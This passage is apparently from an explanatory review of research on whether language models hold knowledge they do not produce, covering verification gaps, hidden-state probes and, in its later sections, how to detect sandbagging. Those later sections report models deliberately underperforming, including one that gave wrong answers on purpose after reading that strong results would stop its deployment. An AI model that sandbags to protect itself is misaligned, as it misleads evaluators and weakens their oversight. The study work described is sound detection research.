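Guessing accounts for almost the entire average gap in every model. The researchers report that the gap is wider in smaller models of each family, but a raw gap widens automatically as a model knows less. The averages can still hide real gaps for some facts if the models were correspondingly worse at judging others.

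### Settling a dispute

GPT 5.4's gap on basketball games from around 2013 does survive the correction for chance. The model produced 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. To show what this could mean in practice, Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score, that Alice is right, and that the two ask the model to judge each score separately.

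If the two verdicts are independent, we can multiply their probabilities. The table also shows what would happen if the model knew the scores of 68% of the games and, for the rest, accepted any score with a probability of 37.5%. That model would also accept 80% of true scores and reject 88% of false ones.

| Outcome | Calculation | Independent verdicts | Model knows or guesses | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
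| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% | 75.5% | 25% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% | 12.5% | 25% |

The 2.4% depends heavily on independence. If the model's mistakes are concentrated on games it knows nothing about, Bob wins three times as often.

Asking for the score would serve Alice better than the "coin flip" that Davidson and colleagues contrast with her 70%. The model gives the right score 50% of the time, but its wrong answers will usually be some third score that supports neither her nor Bob. Suppose the model never produces Bob's score, and the two toss a coin whenever it fails to settle the dispute. Alice then wins 75% of the time if they ask for the score (50% outright and 25% on the toss). She wins 84% of the time if they ask for verdicts (70.4%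 outright and half of the 27.2% that remain undecided), so verification still helps her, but only by 9 percentage points.

The apparent gap in knowledge shrinks too. Correcting for chance lowers the model's balanced accuracy from 84% to 68%, which reduces the lead of verification over generation from 34 points to 18, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

Some of those 18 points may come from false scores that are easy to reject. If a team won 102–98, changing the score by a few points can make the other team the winner. A model that remembered only who won could reject that false score without knowing the true one.

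### No gain on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues had earlier found almost no gap on facts. They gave the 21 models from their mathematics tests 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark built from questions people typed into Google. Each model again judged its own answers. Keeping only the answers a model rated highly changed its accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. The researchers argue that a model can answer a trivia question only if it learned the fact in training, and that it relies on the same fact to judge the answer.

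Davidson and colleagues reply that Natural Questions may ask about well-covered facts, for which models have already passed both thresholds. That would explain the result if the models had answered nearly every question correctly, but the Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly. A model could still get such a score by knowing some facts thoroughly and others not at all, with few between the two thresholds. But it would be odd if this were true of all 21 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

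A better explanation is that the studies measured verification differently. Davidson and colleagues supplied the true answer, while Song and colleagues let each model choose only among its own answers. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and, for each of the other 60, repeats the same wrong answer every time. Its selection gain is zero even if its verdicts are perfect, because it never has both a right and a wrong answer to choose between. If someone supplied the correct answers to those 60 questions, the model might recognize half of them.

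Models are also poor at rejecting their own mistakes. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, by having 14 models pick the best of their own sampled answers and comparing the results with random picks. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose only from 79.9% with random picks to 80.1% with its own, and the smallest Llama 2 base model's fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Only two of the 14 models made statistically significant gains, the larger of which was 3.2 points.

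The researchers then kept the right answers but replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a king might have a river among its candidates. The models were now much better at choosing the right answer than at producing it. Since the right answers had not changed, the models had failed to pick them out earlier because their own mistakes seemed plausible to them. The easier test is also weaker evidence of what the models knew, because they could reject a river without knowing anything about kings.

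Song and colleagues may also have underestimated how well models recognize correct answers on Natural Questions. They used only one-word verdicts, which had been unreliable in their mathematics tests. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched one on a list, so a model that rightly accepted a different wording would have lost credit.

A test may fail to show that a model recognizes a fact either because the model had too little exposure to the fact to learn it or because the choice of candidates hides what it learned. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model and the same facts. Davidson and colleagues controlled exposure in their training experiments but did not measure selection gain.

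### Why weak exposure is enough

A little training can be enough for a model to recognize the right answer, because it only has to distinguish that answer from the wrong candidates it is shown. To produce the answer, the model has to rank it above everything else it might write.

If a few sentences about Hoibalbali raise the probability that a model names it as the cure from one in a billion to one in 10,000, the model will still almost never give that answer. But if the probability of a wrong name has stayed at one in a billion, the right name is 100,000 times as likely as the wrong one, which could be an excellent signal for a model judging between them. The models that Razin and colleagues trained to score Hamiltonian cycles judged them by changes in probability of this kind. Ordinary models don't necessarily judge this way, but the example shows how an association can be strong enough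 for a model to recognize the right answer even when it is far too weak for the model to produce it.

Weak exposure to a fact in training therefore predicts a gap even when the model withholds nothing. The eight models trained on invented facts had no reason to conceal them, yet they could verify the facts before they could recall them. This explanation also predicts gaps for facts with moderate coverage, which is where they appeared in commercial models. A model that was withholding answers would have no obvious reason to hide basketball scores from 2013 while giving those from 2023, unless it was imitating ordinary ignorance.

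Models from different companies share some mistakes, which also suggests thin coverage. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected the same true share-price values more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Sparse or conflicting sources could cause these shared errors.

### Stored facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text that preceded the fact in the article, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two asked for the second item in the fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked for the first item, such as which band played its first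 gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had eight attempts at each question and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. When they had to answer without thinking first, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts.

The test for recall was stricter than the test for storage, however. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recallable only if it passed all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass at least one of the two tasks 99% of the time and all four questions only 66% of the time. The definitions alone could therefore produce a difference as large as the one the researchers found. A model's results on questions about the same fact will be correlated, though, which would make this effect smaller.

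Comparisons that use the same standard for both groups are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This is consistent with the exposure thresholds, since a model may be able to produce a rarely mentioned fact in its original context but not in response to a bare question.

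The direction of the question also mattered. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed the questions about where Oasis first played, and others like them, 82.9% of the time, but passed the reversed questions only 74% of the time. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and nine found them easier. The models seem to have learned the connection in both directions, even though they had more trouble producing the answer in one of them. (The wrong options for the reversed questions may also have been easier to rule out.)

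In models trained to reason at length, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Their answers also became more consistently correct, so they weren't just producing a wider range of guesses. An ordinary change in settings therefore brought out much of the knowledge these models didn't use when answering immediately. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the knowledge other researchers have found in models' internal states may also be available with the right context.

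Davidson and colleagues found no such improvement when they raised reasoning effort from low to medium. GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%. The OpenAI models mainly accepted more claims, both true and false. GPT 5.4 Mini went from accepting 71% of true claims to accepting 91%, but from rejecting 54% of false ones to rejecting only 43%.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared two settings that both allowed some thinking. Most of the benefit may come from the first few steps. The facts were also different. Thinking about Oasis may lead a model to Manchester and then to its clubs, but little it could think about would lead it to the numbers in an old lottery draw. Reasoning can help a model find a stored fact but can't make up for too little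 exposure to it, so reasoning would not close a gap where the model has learned only enough to recognize the answer.

### Refusals and guesses about the test

A refusal counts as a failure to generate, so it can widen the gap even if the model could have answered. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 30%, but if it could have correctly answered 10 of those it declined, its ability is 40%. The model literally withheld those 10 answers, though perhaps only because its developer trained it not to guess.

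In the tests by Davidson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on lottery numbers, less often on basketball and least often on share prices. It also did worst on lottery numbers. The two smaller Gemini models never refused, so the gap differs between models partly because some refuse more readily than others. GPT 5.4 Nano's many refusals probably concealed very little, because it got nothing right when it answered. None of the models refused to give a verdict, even about facts they had declined to state.

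A different problem with verdicts is that a model may judge a claim by guessing how the researchers built the test. In two responses about old lottery draws, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this without relying on any memory of the draw. In one, it reasoned that statements in prompts like this often come from accurate datasets, and treated the numbers as correct. In the other, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test whether it would hallucinate, and treated them as false.

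If half the claims in a test are true, guesses of this kind will be right about half the time. Correcting for chance removes most of their effect on the average score, but it can't show which individual verdicts were guesses. A single correct verdict on an answer that the model failed to produce may therefore reflect no knowledge of the fact.

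## Evidence from inside the model: right answers ranked first but never produced

A model's answers and verdicts both come from its output, the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. To compute these, the model first turns the text into hidden states, long lists of numbers at each layer of the network. A hidden state can contain information that barely affects the output. Researchers look for it by training a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using the hidden states for labelled answers, and then testing it on new questions. If the probe picks out correct answers better than the model's output does, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the output doesn't fully reflect.

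The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who also found the Volvo B58 case.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define how much a model knows about a question by how well it ranks the possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

*K* = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

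If every correct answer scores above every wrong one, *K* is 1, which counts as full knowledge under this measure. Random scores would give about 0.5. Ranking many answers is more informative than marking one, because a single answer may be right or wrong by luck. Ranking also tests whether the model recognizes different names for the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

The value of *K* depends on how the candidate answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output. One is the probability that the model would write the candidate answer, computed as the product of its token probabilities. Another is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question and the candidate and asked whether the candidate is correct. The probe gives an internal score, based on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the candidate together. A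 model has hidden knowledge, in this technical sense, if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external score.

The Volvo question had two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Wrong answers ranked below "Volvo" | Wrong answers ranked below "Volvo Buses" | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
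| The same, adjusted for answer length | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| Probability of judging it true | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but only narrowly. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six candidates. Random scores would produce a perfect ranking one time in 15 on average, so this example is weak evidence on its own.

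### A thousand attempts per question

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked who made a product, who wrote a book, which label represented a musician, or who someone had married. Each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and a separate Qwen model compared the answers with a reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of the Qwen model's decisions by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time. If a model never produced the reference answer, they added it to the list of candidates.

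The probe had a higher average *K* than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank about 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's probability of judging the answer true, so this gap is in addition to the ordinary gap between generating and verifying.

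For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter criteria, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The probe ranked the right answer first in about one in six of the cases where the model never produced it. That is much more often than chance if the list of wrong answers is long. On the questions about spouses, the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a right answer placed at random would come first less than 1% of the time. But some lists were very short, as the Volvo example shows.

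### Choosing answers with the probe

The researchers also tested whether using the probe to choose among a model's 1,000 answers improved accuracy. The table compares this method with generating a single answer by always taking the most probable next token.

| Model | Single answer | Most probable sampled answer | Probe's choice | Probe's choice with the right answer added | At least one sampled answer correct |
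|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 49.8% |
| Average | 21.2% | 22.3% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and choosing the most probable answer would have given almost half of that gain. Adding the right answers the model hadn't written would have raised accuracy to 32.0%. This method couldn't reach that figure in practice, because adding the right answer requires knowing it, but the figure shows how often the probe would have chosen the right answer if the model had written it.

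For about 21% of the questions, the probe also ranked a wrong answer first when the models had written a right one. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe ranked a correct one first for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed these right answers without knowing them, which is plausible with 1,000 attempts.

Gemma had the largest gap in *K* but gained the least accuracy from the probe (1 point, or 5 with the right answers added). Llama had the smallest gap, but its accuracy rose by 3 points, or 12 with the right answers added. One possible reason is that *K* counts every pair, while choosing an answer depends only on which one comes first. A probe that moves the right answer from 40th place to third raises *K* a lot but still doesn't select that answer. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure how many more questions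 the models could have answered.

### Does ranking an answer first mean knowing it?

The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions but gave the models no comparable training in judging answers, so some of the gap may come from the labels. The probe can't have learned who made the B58 from those labels, because the researchers removed facts that overlapped with the test. It also worked almost as well with half as much training data, so it seems to rely on something fairly general.

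The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. For each training question, the correct example was an answer from the model that matched the reference in Wikidata, a public database. The wrong example was sampled at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The probe may have partly learned to recognize the style of a Wikidata entry, and the right answers the researchers added to the test also came from Wikidata. This could help explain why it scored "Volvo Buses" so far above "Volvo", although the longer name is also more precise. The researchers could have tested this with a classifier that saw only the text of the question and answer, but they compared the probe only with scores from the model's own output.

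Their design rules out the possibility that the probe had only learned which answers the model was likely to write, since such a probe would have ranked the answers that were never sampled near the bottom. The researchers used the model's own plausible mistakes as wrong examples partly to keep the probe from learning this shortcut. They also trained it mainly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to compare answers instead of detecting which questions were hard for the model. They did not test how much this choice mattered.

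The test may also have been too easy. Full knowledge is defined as ranking a right answer above every plausible wrong one, but the only wrong answers in the test were ones the model had sampled. The researchers added right answers that the model almost never wrote, but they didn't add equally unlikely wrong ones. Gemma's wrong answers included "BMW Group" and "Stellantis", but not "Volvo Trucks" or "Scania". If the probe had scored "Volvo Trucks" above the right answer, "Volvo Buses", Gemma would no longer have counted as having full knowledge.

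Gekhman and colleagues reply that nobody can list every possible answer, since a question about someone's spouse has billions of them, and that the model's own mistakes are harder to reject than random names. This is reasonable, but the mistakes a model is most likely to write aren't necessarily the ones a probe is most likely to score as correct.

Ranking answers to the same question is a better test of whether a model has information about a particular fact than the method in earlier studies, which had probes classify single statements as true or false. A probe could do well at that classification just by detecting uncertainty.

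The results may also not apply to larger models. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used only one wording of each question, because sampling and marking so many answers is expensive. The gap varied fourfold between models of similar size, so it is hard to predict for other models.

### How much was already in the output?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, arguing that most of this "hidden" knowledge is already in a model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each one followed from its premises. Half were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

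When given one valid and one invalid conclusion picked at random, a probe scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time. Much of this information was also in the model's output. The model always gave "yes" a higher raw score (logit) than "no", but the lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking conclusions by the size of this lead placed the valid one above the invalid one 89% of the time.

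The model was in effect using the wrong cut-off. When Villuri and colleagues required a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the size of the lead ranked 98% of pairs correctly, less than a percentage point below the probe.

This explains well why a model with useful information can give useless verdicts, but it doesn't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, which a different cut-off leaves unchanged. They also calculated the probability of "correct" by comparing the model's scores for just two options, as in the logic study.

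The two studies may differ because the logic test gave the model all the premises, while the questions about authors and manufacturers required it to use stored facts. Villuri and colleagues did find a larger advantage for a probe when a model had to track short paths on a grid. The probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the model's output. On longer paths, which the model couldn't track, both were close to chance.

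They also found, more worryingly for studies that use probes, that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. Automatic rules for marking answers could also create a false signal. Gekhman and colleagues used more careful marking and compared answers to the same question, so their results may not have the same fault. But without a comparison based only on the text, we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage came from how the answers looked.

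### Information specific to one model

A probe can also predict whether a model will be right by detecting only how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes were trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model given the same question. Across full test sets, probes trained on a model's own states had little or no consistent advantage over those trained on another model's.

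However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own states to predict its success. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states predicted its success about 5% better than another model's states did on factual questions, but no better in mathematics. This fits the idea that models differ in which facts they can retrieve, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely apparent from the problem itself.

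These probes used only the question and didn't compare answers, so they don't show whether a model has stored the right answer when it gives a wrong one. That is what Gekhman and colleagues wanted to measure. The probes do show that predicting a model's success doesn't establish that the model has private knowledge of the answer.

### Hidden without being withheld

If the probe read real information about the facts, the study by Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in the technical sense. It found no sign of withheld effort. The researchers told the models to answer the questions, and nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to conceal who wrote a book or made a bus. Gemma also readily accepted "Volvo Buses" when shown that answer, which would be unlikely if it were trying to conceal it.

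A retrieval failure is a simpler explanation of the pattern. A model that sees "Volvo Buses" can use anything it has learned about the company, while a model that sees only the question must first recall the company. This explanation is also consistent with the results of Calderon and colleagues, who found that reversing questions made answers harder to produce but no harder to choose from a list.

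Weak exposure in training could also leave a model able to recognize an answer but not recall it. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of this kind rarely check what the model saw during training. Gekhman and colleagues didn't check this, so we don't know whether the answers ranked first but never produced had appeared in training less often than those the models could produce.

A model that deliberately avoided right answers could leave the same evidence, with hidden states that separate right from wrong and an output that doesn't. The probe can show that information is present, but not why the model failed to use it. (Researchers have also trained probes specifically to detect deliberate underperformance, which is a different task.)

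### Hidden states and correct code

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a similar signal in programming. They paired correct and incorrect programs for the same task and measured how the model's hidden states differed within each pair. They then found a main direction of variation in these differences and scored new programs by how far the model's hidden states for them lay along it. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

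In one test, the models had to identify the correct program among four. In another, the researchers used the same kind of score to choose the best of ten programs that a model itself had written. The table shows the results on BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks. The internal scores in both tests used a direction found from other BigCodeBench tasks.

| Model | Correct among four: most probable program | Correct among four: best prompted verdict | Correct among four: internal score | Model's own ten: random choice | Model's own ten: internal score |
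|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

The internal score did much better than the models' verdicts at finding the correct program among four. But the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three wrong ones came from other language models. The internal score could therefore have reflected who wrote a program instead of whether it worked. Choosing the program the models assigned the highest probability was right only about 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing, which suggests that the difference in style was large.

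Both that difference and the advantage disappeared when all the programs came from the same model. The internal score did worse than random choice for all four models, but only by a few tasks. That is too few to show that the score was harmful, but the results give no sign that it helped.

Directions found from other sets of programs did somewhat better. The best result for OpenCoder was 8.4%, compared with 7.6% for random choice. On HumanEval, the internal score beat random choice for some models but not others. Ribeiro and colleagues report that few of the differences in these ranking tests were statistically significant. They also leave open whether the score reflects an understanding of the code or surface patterns that often go with correct code. In the later study by Campos and colleagues, a probe helped with one model but not consistently with another, which is further reason for caution.

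### Answers that appear before the reasoning is finished

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, made a related claim without looking inside the models. They wrote in their subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it". They had models solve problems with written reasoning, then cut the reasoning off after the first 10%. From that point, they let the model continue freely eight times. They also forced the model to answer at once by adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".

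Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode reached the right answer in at least six of eight free continuations on 70% of MATH-500 problems, but its forced answer was right on only 34%. On 208 of the 500 problems (42%), the free continuations usually succeeded but the forced answer was wrong. The difference appeared in all five model configurations and with five ways of asking for the answer.

One problem asked for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight free continuations gave the right answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem defined *f*(*x*) as 2 to the power *x* and asked for the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of *f*.

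These mistakes look like unfinished calculations. The paper's appendices support that reading, since the free continuations were about 5% longer than the reasoning the researchers had cut off. The models were still working through the rest of the calculation, and nothing shows that they had already computed the answer.

The first 10% of the reasoning also added little. On the problems Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% mark. If being able to reach the answer later counts as already knowing it, the model also "knew" these answers before it began. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the opening with random tokens, accuracy fell by only 3 points. They take this to show that the answer was deeply embedded, but it could equally mean that the model didn't need the opening.

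The paper also reports a much larger advantage over starting from scratch, of 13 points on MATH-500 and 30 on harder science questions. But the method in that comparison could use later parts of the reasoning, or the full solution if the continuations didn't agree, so the result doesn't show how much the model had worked out after the first 10%.

The experiment is still a good warning that tests demanding an immediate answer can badly underestimate what a model can do when it has time to work. But a model can also lose a right answer while reasoning. Wang and Zhu found 29 problems on which the smaller Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in its reasoning and then replaced it with a wrong one. Nobody had asked the model to underperform, yet its final answers hid an ability that was visible in its reasoning.

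## Deliberate underperformance: experiments, and how to tell it from inability

Sandbagging is hard to study because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, a model's true ability may be unknown. Researchers therefore create models that they know are underperforming. They instruct some models to do badly and train others to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, a trained model shows its full ability, so the difference between its scores with and without the password is the amount it withholds. The researchers can then give the model to someone who doesn't have the password and see whether they notice the underperformance or recover the ability.

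Password-locked models are imperfect stand-ins for a model that decides to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic and dependent on context. The underperformance of password-locked models clearly depends on context, but they may have learned only a habit of doing badly, with no goal behind it.

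### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could pick out sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar did badly on many kinds of test without its password, while Oak did badly only on computer-security challenges. The other three were honest, though some had harmless quirks such as switching languages mid-answer. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, spent up to 160 person-hours studying them, then had another 80 in which it could also train them.

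| Model | Sandbagging? | Investigators' probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

The investigators got one model right in the first round and two in the second, when tossing a coin for each would get two or three right on average. In the first round they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident predictions.)

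The investigators read too much into honest mistakes. Yew was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. They expected more from a model of that apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They did this despite having an unmodified copy of the same small model, which they knew to be honest, for comparison. An automated analysis of Baobab treated its score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious partly because it was so close to 50%.

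Most of their first-round predictions, though, relied on changing the prompt, which largely misled them. They tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

Probes did better. The investigators trained them on the models' hidden states while the models played honest and dishonest characters, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. Cedar's scores were lower when it had its password, even after the researchers accounted for which questions it got right, so the probes were detecting more than wrong answers. But they also reacted to Baobab's quirks and missed Oak's sandbagging, and the investigators didn't fully trust them. Probes the researchers later trained specifically on sandbagging were about as useful.

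### Recovery from one correct example

When the investigators could train the models, they trained all of them except Yew, which they didn't have time for. They trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude model solving a test problem, and kept the version that scored best. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. A single worked problem can't teach a model graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, so Cedar must already have had most of that ability.

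The investigators also ran out of time to train Oak on a security challenge. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score on security challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training must have come from something else, perhaps better use of the tools.

Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test. Most of the models learned to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy a winning game. Choosing the best-scoring version after training also tends to inflate every model's gains. A large improvement therefore shows that a model wasn't performing at its best before, but not that it was deliberately holding back, because the same improvement in an honest model also reflects hidden capability.

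The example had to come from the right kind of test. Training Cedar on one science problem raised its score on security challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its score on them. An investigator who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging may have to train it on every task of interest. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals.

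### Adding noise to a model

If a model has learned not to use an ability, slight damage might disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested this by adding random numbers to models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They increased the noise in small steps, repeated the test with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio,

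φ = *m* / *b*,

where *b* is accuracy without noise and *m* is the highest accuracy with it. Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Sandbagging models, most of which the researchers had instructed to fail, had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen in training.

Random guessing could account for part of the highest ratios. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had the ratio of 10.3 on school science questions, most of which have four options. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. If the noise had only made it guess at random, its accuracy would have risen to about 25%, for a ratio of at least 2.5 without any recovered knowledge. Guessing doesn't explain the results on GSM8K, where models have to write the answer themselves. On that test, Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.8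 when sandbagging and 1.14 when honest.

In another test, the researchers instructed Mistral Large, an openly available model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on GSM8K problems. While looking through files, the model found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved about 20 of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that it would give wrong answers to stay below the limit. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the note. The noise may have made the model ignore the note, but the result would still show that the model could solve the problems it had got wrong.

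Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on Cedar and Oak after their game, with much weaker results. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they did well, which is too close for an investigator to reliably tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models they had only told to fail, so trained underperformance may be harder to disrupt than obedience to a prompt. But the two password-locked models Tice and colleagues tested had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0, so training alone doesn't explain the low ratios for Cedar and Oak.

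### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists can test whether someone is faking memory loss. They repeatedly show the person a picture and later ask which of two pictures it was. Someone who remembers nothing will be right about half the time. Someone who gets only 30 of 100 right has almost certainly recognized the pictures and avoided them, because someone guessing at random would score that low only about once in 25,000 tests.

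Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this with three small models on 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. In one condition he told the models to deliberately underperform, and in another to pick the option least likely to be correct. The table shows their accuracy in economics.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
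|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

None of the models scored below chance in any of the four subjects when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, but by favouring options E and F (58% of its choices combined) rather than by avoiding correct answers. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction to underperform raised Llama's accuracy by 33 points.

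To check whether the wrong answers at E and F happened to be especially tempting, Cacioli rotated the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E about half the time before and after the rotation. It was right on 72% of questions where E was correct, but only 4% where A was. Since it chose E more often when E was correct, it wasn't avoiding correct answers in that position.

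However, the follow-up's main planned test was inconclusive. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions, but Llama did so on 37%. Only Llama followed the instruction in this study, so an unusual preference for certain letters may not be a general sign of sandbagging. A letter preference can also look like deliberate avoidance of correct answers. If most correct answers had been at A, Llama would have scored below chance without recognizing any of them.

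Qwen and Phi could score far below chance when told exactly what to do, so they had the information they needed to do it. Phi-3-medium must also have scored below chance in the noise experiment, where the prompt told it to answer incorrectly. But even a genuine below-chance score doesn't show that a model could have given the right answers. Suppose a model can only narrow ten options down to five that always include the right one. It would score 20% by guessing among those five and 0% by choosing from the other five. The 0% would show some knowledge, but much less than a perfect score would.

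### The same question in formal and casual wording

A model that deliberately underperforms on tests should do better when it doesn't realize it is being tested. In a small pilot, three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the same biosecurity questions worded formally, like test items, and casually, like messages from ordinary users, with informal spelling and punctuation.

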